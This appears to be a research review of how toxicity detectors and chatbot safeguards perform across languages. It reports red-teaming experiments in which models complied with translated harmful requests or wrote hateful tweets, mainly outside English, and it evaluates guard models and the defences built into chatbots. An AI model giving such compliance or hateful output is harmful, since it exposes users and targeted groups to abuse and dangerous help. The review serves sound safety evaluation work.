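A detector can learn an insult only if its training data contains the insult or something close to it, so scarce data mainly causes detectors to miss toxicity. Mustafa and Wu cite a test from Singapore in which WildGuard scored an F1 of 0.79 on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.02 on Tamil, so it almost certainly missed nearly all the harmful Tamil messages. In the same test, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 0.67 on Singlish to almost zero on Chinese, a language with an enormous amount of digital text. A detector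 can therefore fail for lack of safety training in a language even when other text in that language is plentiful.

The amount of data in a language doesn't by itself determine how well a detector performs. In a shared task on hate speech in four languages, Bodo, spoken in north-east India, had the least data, yet the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English. The Bodo examples were easier on average, and annotators agreed on them more often. Perspective's error on German shows that a detector can still do badly in a language with plenty of data.

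Labelled chatbot conversations were scarce even in English when Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from real prompts in 2023. In their tests, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts and OpenAI's tool of the time caught 11.7%. A small language model trained on Jigsaw's comments caught 19% with a precision of 57%. The same model trained on ToxicChat caught 69% with a precision of 76%. Some of that gain comes from training and testing on prompts from the same source, but the improvement still suggests that a lack of suitable examples causes both misses and false alarms.

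ToxicChat is of little use for studying other languages, because Lin and colleagues removed all non-English input before labelling. The four researchers who labelled the data were chosen for a task in English, and all spoke it fluently.

Developers often fill such gaps with machine translation. According to Mustafa and Wu, 77% of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples are machine translations. A detector trained on translations can miss toxicity because they contain few local insults, and it can raise false alarms because a clumsy translation can make an ordinary word look suspicious. If the test examples are also translations, neither problem will show up in the results.

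The experts Shahid and colleagues interviewed gave examples of how dated or skewed such text can be. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over what people speak now. Tanzanian researchers complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over their standard Swahili. For Quechua, companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are poor training material for recognising abuse on social media.

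### Tokens and word forms

Most language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before processing it. The usual methods choose tokens by how often they occur in the training data. This works well for English, which has a lot of data and fairly simple word forms.

Quechua builds long words out of meaningful parts. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima-* ("speak"), *-nqa* (the future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer trained on little Quechua may split the word in the wrong places, leaving the model with meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that a tokenizer based on grammar had performed significantly better.

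Some older detection systems also reduce each word to a root. A Tamil researcher described a program that shortened *mulaicchu*, a word for nipples that often appears in sexual harassment, to *mulai*, "sprout", so the detector didn't flag it. Stretched spellings also cause errors. People write *aammaa* both as an enthusiastic "yes" and as a distortion of "mother" in sexist insults, and the researcher said models often confuse the two.

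In all of these examples, detectors missed toxicity. The same confusion could also cause false alarms. For instance, a detector that learned *aammaa* as an insult could flag everyone who used it to write an enthusiastic "yes". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* explains that weaknesses of this kind have led some developers to replace tokens with single characters or bytes, as in newer versions of Perspective.

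### Slang and reclaimed words

Detectors miss toxicity expressed in new slang until someone adds the slang to their training data. During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to spread ethnic hatred. By 2022, a phrase from a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), had replaced it. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that he could not study either period properly because social media companies had closed off their data.

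Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, cause false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an earlier English test in which four detectors correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of such uses. The same detectors almost never flagged harmless swearing, as in "That's a great fucking idea", probably because training data contains a lot of cheerful swearing but few friendly slurs.

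Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open detectors in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. A small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

All three authors run or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the paper argues for that approach. Their test uses public data and models that anyone can download, so others can check it. But all the reclaimed slurs in the test are English, so the size of the problem in other languages is unknown.

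### Mixed languages, borrowed alphabets and wrong labels

Millions of people type Hindi in Latin letters or switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, all three guard models missed more hate in Hindi written in Latin letters than in any other language. The table shows the share of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or swearing) that each detector missed and the share of harmless sentences it flagged. Many of the harmless sentences are meant to resemble hate.

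| Detector | Language | Implicit hate missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | English | 9% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Arabic | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | English | 1% | 61% |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 16% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | Hindi in Latin letters | 40% | 57% |

Both models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed much of the hate. An audit that counted only false alarms would therefore make it seem that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard had more false alarms in Arabic than in any other language, and more misses than in any except Hindi, although its makers trained it on both languages.

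The Hindi sentences were not hard to understand, since individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the hateful and harmless ones. An older classifier missed only 19% of the implicit hate, but mostly because it flagged so many sentences, including 58% of the harmless ones. The guard models were also used outside their intended task, since their makers designed them to judge requests to chatbots rather than single hateful statements.

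Unusual text can cause false alarms too. Some defences against jailbreaks block any message whose wording a language model scores as improbable. Mustafa and Wu cite a study in which these filters blocked 87% of harmless Bengali questions and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages. Developers may not notice such errors, because 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review do not account for dialects or mixed languages.

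Misidentifying a message's language makes both errors more likely, because the message can go to the wrong detector or the wrong moderator. The experts told Shahid and colleagues that common tools label Tamil in Latin letters as English and confuse Arabic with Persian and Urdu because the scripts overlap. One company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Nobody in the interviews measured how many moderation errors this caused, and the number would depend on whether the service uses language labels to choose a detector.

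### Norms that differ between cultures

A detector can interpret every word correctly and still misjudge a message, because what counts as an insult varies between cultures. A Swahili researcher explained that Americans call a friend "dawg", while in Kenya the word is disrespectful. The researcher also said that calling someone fat, an insult in America, can suggest beauty and wealth in Africa. A detector applying American standards would therefore miss the insult in "dawg" and wrongly flag "fat". According to an industry expert on Arabic, false alarms also occur because models learn to associate "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with violence. The phrase appears in Western news mostly in reports of terrorism, though people say it in everyday joy and sorrow.

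*IndoSafety*, an Indonesian benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, has categories for regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. The widely used lists of harms behind PolyGuard and Llama Guard have none of these. Whether to add them is a political question as well as a linguistic one. Native speakers can report that criticism of the Thai monarchy offends many Thais, but a chatbot company must still decide whether to restrict it. De Wynter and colleagues gave all their annotators the same set of values to consult in doubtful cases, which made the labels more consistent but may have hidden some local differences.

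Differences between groups within a country also affect labels. A Tamil researcher's team included survivors of harassment, who recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of the abuse that Indian women get online. The researcher expected the gig workers whom companies hire, most of them men, to mark it as harmless. Annotators can also be too harsh on a group. Sabadin and colleagues cite work on American tweets in which annotators called fewer of those in African American English offensive once they knew the likely dialect. A detector trained on labels made without that knowledge would also call too many of these tweets offensive.

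### When native speakers disagree

Native speakers' judgements are better evidence than translated tests, but native speakers don't always agree. Schouten and colleagues had three fluent or native speakers judge each Reddit comment in the study's six languages. Agreement about whether a comment was potentially toxic, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Agreement among the Arabic annotators, who came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan, was 0.42.

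The comments were harder than average to judge because a language model had selected discussions likely to contain hate. The researchers' closer analysis found that many disagreements reflected defensible readings, but it covered only 47 English comments. The annotators agreed on whether each of these comments was toxic and differed over what it implied, so the analysis cannot explain why people disagree about toxicity itself.

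In Sabadin and colleagues' test, native French speakers rated as hateful 55% of the sentences officially labelled harmless. Three guard models did about as well as the French annotators, but only because the annotators scored so low.

An invented example shows how much this can affect a toxicity rate. Three native speakers judge 1,000 chatbot messages. All three call 20 of the messages toxic, two call another 20 toxic, and only one calls a further 40 toxic. Fleiss' kappa is 0.55, within the range that Schouten and colleagues found. The "true rate" is 2% if toxicity requires a unanimous vote, 4% if it requires a majority and 8% if one vote is enough.

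A correction for detector error can't remove this uncertainty, since it only estimates how a particular group of judges would have labelled the messages under a particular voting rule. If researchers required a majority vote to label a Polish message toxic but only a single vote for a Dutch one, Dutch could look twice as toxic even if the judges voted identically in both languages. Researchers could avoid this by using one rule for every language, and publishing the individual votes would let readers check whether a different rule would change the ranking.

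## Experiments on chatbots' replies in different languages

To test whether a chatbot itself behaves differently by language, researchers give it either the same requests in several languages or requests matched for toxicity, and compare the replies. They can't tell this from chat logs, because toxic replies tend to follow toxic messages and speakers of different languages send different messages.

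A 2026 experiment found that some models behave worst in English. Researchers have usually expected assistants to behave worse in languages with less data, because companies do most of their safety training in English. Several early experiments seemed to confirm this, but one of them, from 2024, was smaller than the 2026 experiment and relied on Perspective to score the replies.

### Continuing toxic text in 17 languages

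Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a set of 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages, mostly from existing web text. They cut each document in half and gave models the first half to continue. For nine languages, including French, Korean and Polish, they found so little toxic text that they added machine translations, which make up about 17% of the whole set.

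The researchers tested 62 models on a smaller sample of 5,000 prompts per language, with ten continuations for each prompt. They compared languages using six multilingual models. The table gives the mean Perspective score of the continuations for three of them:

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
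| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

Jain and colleagues found that all six models scored highest for toxicity in the low-resource group of languages, and they conclude that toxicity rises as language resources fall. However, the differences are small and uneven. GPT-3.5-Turbo's mean score rose by only 0.019 from the high-resource group to the low-resource group, while its scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.2. It produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more for 26% of prompts in high-resource languages, 29% in medium and 27% in low. Three of the four BLOOMZ models scored lower in the medium-resource group than in the high-resource group.

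Even the languages classed as "low" have a fair amount of data, because the researchers could only use languages that Perspective supports. The experiment therefore has no results for languages such as Swahili or Javanese.

The researchers used Perspective both to choose the prompts and to score the continuations, so it affected the results twice. They took equal numbers of documents from each quarter of its scale. If Perspective scores German text too high, relatively mild German documents will fall in the most toxic quarter. Those should lead to milder continuations, which Perspective will then score too high. The two errors shift the continuations' scores in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger without human labels.

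When Jain and colleagues gave the multilingual models translated WildChat messages to answer, instead of web pages to continue, the output was less toxic.

### ChatGPT's apparent problem with German

An earlier experiment on ChatGPT shows how a detector's error can be mistaken for an error by the chatbot. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) first used Perspective to score the toxicity of 52,002 English replies from GPT-4. Only 13 scored above 0.5. The average score was 0.036 for replies to creative writing requests and 0.018 for replies to coding questions.

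To compare languages, the researchers used the ten prompts that had produced the most toxic replies, 20 requests for insults and ten random prompts. GPT-3.5 translated these into the other languages that Perspective supports, and GPT-4 answered them. Perspective scored each reply twice, first in its own language and then in English translation. These are some of the mean scores for the insult requests:

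| Language | Reply in its own language | Reply translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.602 | 0.395 |
| Portuguese | 0.526 | 0.382 |
| Czech | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| English | 0.406 | 0.387 (paraphrased) |
| Dutch | 0.392 | 0.435 |
| Hindi | 0.279 | 0.211 |

Zhang, Shen and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was more toxic in German and Portuguese, and advised people to be more careful when using it in those languages. But the last column suggests that the higher scores were mostly due to errors by Perspective. Once translated, the German replies scored about the same as the English ones and the Portuguese replies slightly lower. Nogara and colleagues saw the same drop in scores when they translated German tweets.

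Jain and colleagues note that Perspective used separate single-language models for German and Portuguese, the two languages with the highest scores in the ChatGPT experiment. This may help explain the German error, and an investigation could start with those models, though the overlap doesn't prove that they were at fault.

The experiment is too small to rank the other languages. GPT-4's replies to the same 20 English insult requests had mean toxicity scores of 0.478 and 0.543 in other parts of the paper, compared with 0.406 in the language test. That variation is larger than the gap between English and many of the other languages. On the ten most toxic prompts, just paraphrasing the English replies lowered their mean score from 0.421 to 0.251.

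Hindi had the second-lowest toxicity score of the 18 languages on the insult requests, and the lowest once the replies were translated into English. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, however, its score was among the highest. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but both used Perspective to score toxicity. If scarce data reliably made chatbots more toxic, Hindi should have scored high in both.

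### Separating four causes of unsafe replies

Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026). They sent 315 harmful requests from MultiJail to 16 models from five companies, with each request in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four settings for how random the replies were, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, giving about 1.9 million replies.

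GPT-5.2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave usable help with the harmful request, even in polite language, so the results measure compliance rather than toxic wording.

A raw failure rate can't show why a reply was unsafe. The model may be unsafe in general, or the request may be unusually hard to recognise as harmful. The researchers separated such causes with item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from everyone's answers. Here the "students" are the model configurations, the "questions" are the harmful requests, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The method estimates:

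- the configuration's general safety, θ;
- the prompt's difficulty, β, meaning how hard it is to answer safely in English;
- the language's difficulty, γ, which applies to every prompt in that language;
- the prompt's extra difficulty in one particular language, τ.

A further term, δ, allows a configuration to be more or less safe in a particular language. The probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

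where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

If θ is 3, α is 1 and the other terms are zero, the probability of a safe reply is 95%. In a language with a γ of 0.5, it falls to 92%. If one prompt also has a τ of 2 in that language, the probability for that prompt falls to 62%. That prompt's drop would barely change a failure rate averaged over all 315 prompts.

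The researchers couldn't fully separate γ, a language's general effect, from τ, its effect on a particular prompt, using the replies alone. If every prompt is harder in Thai, the cause could be one general Thai effect or 315 effects, each specific to one prompt. The researchers therefore fixed the language terms at zero for English and chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as reference points. They also assumed that most values of τ are close to zero.

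The method for choosing reference prompts is imperfect. In simulations based on the real data, with 40% of prompts behaving differently between languages, about 17% of the chosen reference prompts were unsuitable. The main finding about English doesn't depend heavily on the choice of reference prompts, because it also appears in the raw failure rates.

### Models that did worst in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The other 39 did worst in another language, and for the GPT models this was often Swahili or Javanese.

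Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so counting models is fairer than counting configurations. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English. With ten languages, English would come last for one or two models by chance. But four of the 16 models are versions of Grok, so the six results aren't all independent.

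Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap between English and Bengali was wider for the versions that answer without reasoning first (35.4% and 18.8%) than for the reasoning versions (10.0% and 6.8%). DeepSeek's failure rate was about 3% across all languages, so a few prompts could have determined which language came last.

The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, another translated set of harmful requests. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53, but they included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight GPT ones that had not been in the first group. Zhang, Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Grok. It also means that a model's weakest language can change with the set of requests.

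The judge, GPT-5.2, could have produced the pattern by missing harmful replies in languages it handles less well. Two of the researchers therefore checked 300 replies, relying on native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and on Google Translate for other languages. One agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of the replies and the other on 97%. Agreement was highest in Arabic, Korean, Swahili and English, and lower in Chinese, Bengali and Javanese, though each language had only 30 replies.

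The choice of judge did affect the overall rates. GPT-4o mini's failure rate was 6.6% when GPT-5.2 judged the replies and 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Still, if a judge had overlooked harm in Swahili or Javanese, English should have looked worst for every company's models, but on MultiJail none of the GPT configurations did worst in English.

Grok may have seemed safer in Bengali or Javanese because it didn't understand the requests. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to flag replies that showed the chatbot hadn't understood the language. It flagged 4% of Grok's Javanese replies and fewer than 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones. After the researchers removed these replies and the requests that the service had blocked, Grok's failure rate was still higher in English (22.3%) than in Javanese (16.1%). The check catches only obvious misunderstandings, such as when the chatbot asks for a translation.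 If Grok mistook a harmful request for a harmless one and answered accordingly, its reply would still count as safe.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues don't have an explanation for why some models do worse in English. Poor translation seems unlikely to be the cause, since it would have affected every company's models.

### How much translation explains

Translation quality, measured automatically, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in one language. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found noticeable problems in 11% of them, but their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

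A few bad translations had a large effect, though. In Bengali, one request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming a car, so answering it isn't necessarily the same failure as answering the English original.

The hot-wiring request also distorts another of the paper's results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues report that the largest gaps tend to involve physical crimes such as theft, rather than more abstract harms such as discrimination. Theft has an average τ of 4.0 among the 100 largest gaps, but at least seven of its 18 entries are the hot-wiring request in different languages. Without those seven, the average is about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination. Weapons average 2.7, so physical and abstract harms may still differ somewhat, but the evidence from theft depends mostly on one request.

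Even a good translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned the FBI or American Social Security numbers, which may make a request seem less threatening to someone reading it in Bengali. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

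### Hateful posts in Singapore's languages

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, looked at hateful language itself. They tested six models in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using hateful statements that for the local languages came from a Singaporean data set. In one task, the model had to reply to a hateful statement in a conversation. In another, it had to turn the statement into a tweet. The table shows the share of tweets that were hateful:

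| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 36% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| SEA-LION | 10% | 18% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| SeaLLM | 9% | 60% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33% | 54% | 75% | 70% | 57% |

All six models wrote the fewest hateful tweets in English, often by a wide margin. Among the other languages, more digital text did not reliably mean fewer hateful tweets. Chinese has far more than Malay, but three of the six models wrote more hateful tweets in Chinese. SeaLLM, built for Southeast Asian languages, did worst in Singlish.

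In the conversation task, by contrast, GPT-4o mini produced hateful replies less than 0.4% of the time in every language, including Tamil. A company that tested only how its chatbot responds to hateful remarks would have missed that it would write hateful tweets in Tamil.

GPT-4o mini also judged the replies, including its own. On labelled examples of hate speech, it was 99% accurate in English and 93% accurate in Tamil. That difference could affect the low rates in the conversation task, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 45%.

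The languages also weren't perfectly matched, with 2,563 statements in English and 1,581 in Malay, and the instructions for the tweet task were always in English. Results changed sharply with the format of the prompt. In one variation, Llama's rate for Chinese tweets fell from 75% to almost zero. The experiment is good evidence that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, had weaker protections outside English for this task, but much weaker evidence for the exact order of the languages.

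### Company tests and public failures

Companies' own safety tests could cover newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states, "Output quality varies by language." Its section on multilingual performance covers two tests of knowledge and reasoning, GMMLU and MILU. High scores on such tests don't guarantee safe behaviour, because a model that understands Swahili well can also give better help with a harmful request in Swahili.

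Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved its behaviour. A newer model is therefore not always safer. A model can also behave differently in a company's own product than in a researcher's test. Jain and colleagues, for example, turned off the safety settings when they tested GPT-3.5-Turbo.

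Published experiments also become outdated quickly. The newest Claude model that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. By November 9, 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it had upgraded the models in its September card.

In July 2025, Grok insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in Turkish-language replies, according to Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan*. Such an incident may seem to show that a chatbot is more prone to abuse in that language. A Turkish court responded by restricting access, but reports differ on how far the order went. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* describes a nationwide ban on the chatbot, while Dawn's *Turkiye blocks chatbot’s content for ridiculing Erdogan, religious values*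 describes a block on a series of its messages.

The case shows that a widely available assistant could produce abuse in Turkish, but not that it was worse in Turkish than in other languages. Around the same time, Grok praised Hitler, and Poland's government planned to report Grok's maker to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians. Bianet links the Turkish replies to an update that reportedly relaxed Grok's safety filters, which could have affected every language. Testing whether Turkish made a difference would require asking Grok the same questions in several languages, before and after the update.

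Whether a case becomes public also depends on who is paying attention. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so prosecutors had a reason to act on replies that might have drawn little notice elsewhere. The later versions of Grok in Zhang, Patel and colleagues' experiment were not generally worse outside English, so it would be wrong to generalize from this case to them, though the experiment didn't include Turkish.

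### Whether less data still means worse replies

A moderator can no longer assume that a chatbot is more toxic in languages with fewer resources, or work out its weakest language from the amount of text available in it. That pattern fits GPT models on MultiJail better than it fits Grok, and it doesn't predict how Chinese, Malay and Singlish rank for the models in the Singapore experiment.

Chatbots still have particular trouble with some requests in the languages with the least data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that, excluding the 40 reference prompts, 44% of requests were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. A language can therefore have a lower overall failure rate than English even if certain requests are much more likely to get an unsafe reply in that language.

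Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. The same prompt was more likely to get a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so testing each prompt only once could easily miss a failure.

These results come mostly from small or fast models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strongest models of late 2026 may have smaller or different gaps between languages. Researchers would need to run the same kind of repeated test on those models to find out.

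## Trials of methods for moderating many languages

Most methods for moderating many languages rely on English. Some translate messages into English, while others translate English training data or use a multilingual model to apply what it learned in English to languages such as Thai. Developers often report good results, but many of them used tests translated from English.

### Translating messages into English

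The simplest method is to translate each message into English and run an English-language toxicity detector on it. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 17 languages, using only texts that people had written and labelled. It combined five translation systems with several detectors and compared the results with those of detectors that read the original text.

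Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows the best result of each kind for nine of the languages:

| Language | Original text, detector trained on data like the test | Original text, detector trained on other data | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
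| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In 13 of 16 languages, translation outperformed detectors trained on data unlike the test data. Compared with detectors trained on data similar to the test data, it did better in three of seven languages, came within 0.01 in three more, and did clearly worse in Russian.

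These counts slightly favour translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best combination for each language after seeing the results, and translation offered more combinations. When they used the same detector for the originals and the translations, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

The results for Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu look wrong. Even the best detector had an AUC below 0.5 in these languages, with or without translation, which is worse than guessing. With so many combinations, some should have scored above 0.5 by luck. Five of the six languages share one data set, MACD, and a mix-up between its toxic and harmless labels could explain the scores. In that case, the detector with the highest AUC would be the worst one. Four of translation's 13 wins came from these six languages. Without them, translation won in nine out of ten languages, losing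 only in Arabic.

Bell and colleagues also tried replacing the English detector, Unitary's toxic-bert, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which they asked to label each translation "toxic" or "not toxic". The detector was more accurate in six of seven low-resource languages. The researchers suggest this is because language models' abilities vary too much between languages. That could explain poor results on text in the original languages, but here both judged the same English translations.

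The difference must therefore come from the final step. Toxic-bert had learned from many comments rated by people, while Llama got a short instruction with no definition of toxicity. The suspicious data may also have affected the result. Amharic and the six languages with scores below 0.5 have the least web text of any in the study. A trial with one small model from 2024 can't show how well today's much stronger models would do.

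Translation can also fail because some language models refuse to translate toxic text, so the detector receives the refusal instead of a translation. Llama 3.1 refused most often with Thai. Further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every text in a hand-checked sample.

Translating text into English and then running an English detector outperformed a multilingual detector by more in languages with more web text and better translations. The method therefore helps least in languages with little web text, which is where moderators most need help. Even a fluent translation can lose an insult such as "shuttlecock", and no English detector can then catch it.

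### One guard model for all languages

A multilingual guard model reads the original message, so it doesn't need a translator. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes one that was trained on 13 languages and supports 100. Bansal and Mishra both work for the company Repello AI.

The researchers started with XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that Detoxify also uses. To choose the training languages, they translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages and averaged the model's internal representations of the requests for each language. Grouping languages with similar averages gave eight clusters. From each cluster, the researchers picked one or two languages with plenty of data, then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them.

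The idea is that a model trained on Hindi should also work in related languages such as Marathi. To test this, Bansal and Mishra trained separate models on Hindi, Chinese or both, and measured their average F1 in six languages from each of two clusters:

| Training language | Indian languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.863 | 0.851 |
| Chinese | 0.827 | 0.858 |
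| Hindi and Chinese | 0.876 | 0.874 |

Training within the cluster made a clear difference for the Indian languages but hardly any for the others. Training on both languages worked best, though this may be partly because it gave the model more training examples.

Training directly on Assamese or Sindhi gave little or no improvement over training on Hindi. In Assamese, the model trained on Assamese scored 0.847 and the one trained on Hindi scored 0.839. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. PolyGuard's small version was trained on 17 languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese. CREST's larger version was not trained on any of those three, but it came within 0.01 of PolyGuard's score in each.

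These results suggest that translating the same English examples into one more language rarely helps much. Both the training data and the tests were machine translations, so the results may not apply to examples written by Assamese speakers.

Results were less consistent on material collected from particular cultures. On the Cultural Kaleidoscope test, F1 scores were 0.76 for the larger PolyGuard, 0.69 for the smaller CREST, 0.57 for the larger CREST and 0.27 for Llama Guard. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge CREST's weakness on this test and connect it to their reliance on machine translation. On IndicSafe, a set of Indian safety examples, the larger CREST scored 0.82 on the original texts and 0.85 on English translations, so even a multilingual guard may do slightly better when text is first translated into English.

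Some of the main tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The larger CREST scored only 0.70 on it, while fourteen configurations of other guard models scored between 0.81 and 0.94 in the trials that *AprielGuard* (2025) reports.

AprielGuard is a guard model from the software company ServiceNow. Its developers translated their English tests into eight languages or varieties, including French, and found similar scores in all of them except Japanese, where it scored slightly lower. All eight have plenty of digital text, so the trial gives little evidence of how well the model works in languages with less, such as Swahili or Javanese.

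A better test in the same paper uses Aya Red-teaming, a human-annotated set of harmful prompts in eight languages that covers both local and global harms. AprielGuard caught 88% of them, Llama Guard 3 caught 62%, and the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 44%. Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages and dialects, caught 94% in its strict setting and 76% in its loose one. *AprielGuard* doesn't break these results down by language.

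### Models for related languages

Another option is to train a guard model for one region or group of related languages. For *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to moderate ten Indian languages and English. They report an average F1 of 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for replies, with English only about 0.01 above the average for the Indian languages.

The small gap is weak evidence about real conversations in India, because most of the test examples are machine-translated. The researchers used Google Translate to translate an existing safety data set, including the test portion. The general examples and jailbreaks were originally in English and the culture-specific ones in Hindi, so every Tamil or Urdu example is a translation. The small gap mainly shows that the model recognises the same content after translation.

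The appendix also gives lower scores for the full model, 0.846 for prompts and 0.834 for replies, without explaining the difference.

Bramhecha and colleagues compared IndicGuard with CultureGuard, a more general multilingual guard model. IndicGuard's F1 score on prompts was higher by an average of 0.065 in the Indian languages and by 0.031 in English. About half of the gain in the Indian languages may therefore not be specific to them.

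The paper's claim that IndicGuard raised no false alarms on XSTest rests on a single prompt. The researchers report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts, 58.57% of the harmful ones and 58.44% of all prompts. XSTest has 450 prompts, and these percentages fit only if the researchers counted 449 as harmful and one as harmless (263/449 is 58.57% and 263/450 is 58.44%). XSTest contains many harmless prompts, so the researchers probably misread its labels, and IndicGuard's real false positive rate on the test remains unknown.

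IndicGuard's performance carried over only partly to languages it had not been trained on. In six such languages, its F1 for prompts ranged from 0.84 in Nepali to 0.75 in Konkani. Konkani speakers would get noticeably worse moderation than Hindi speakers, even on translated text.

### Checking prompts or replies

Checking a prompt can stop a harmful request before the chatbot answers. The advantage of checking the reply is that it covers what the user would see, and a harmful prompt does little damage if the chatbot refuses it.

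The trials don't show that either prompts or replies are easier to moderate in every language. IndicGuard scored higher on replies than on prompts in all six unfamiliar languages, by between 0.005 (Nepali) and 0.037 (Dogri). On culture-specific examples in its training languages, however, it scored lower on replies (0.825) than on prompts (0.852).

In a conversation, AprielGuard checks the chatbot's reply for harmful content and the user's message for attempts to manipulate the chatbot.

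Checking both the prompt and the reply for harm helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose each check misses 20% of harmful exchanges. If the misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. But a guard model that can't recognize a Tamil insult will miss it in both the prompt and the reply, so the share could be as high as 20%. Using the same guard model for both checks therefore doesn't replace testing it in Tamil.

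### Lists of toxic words

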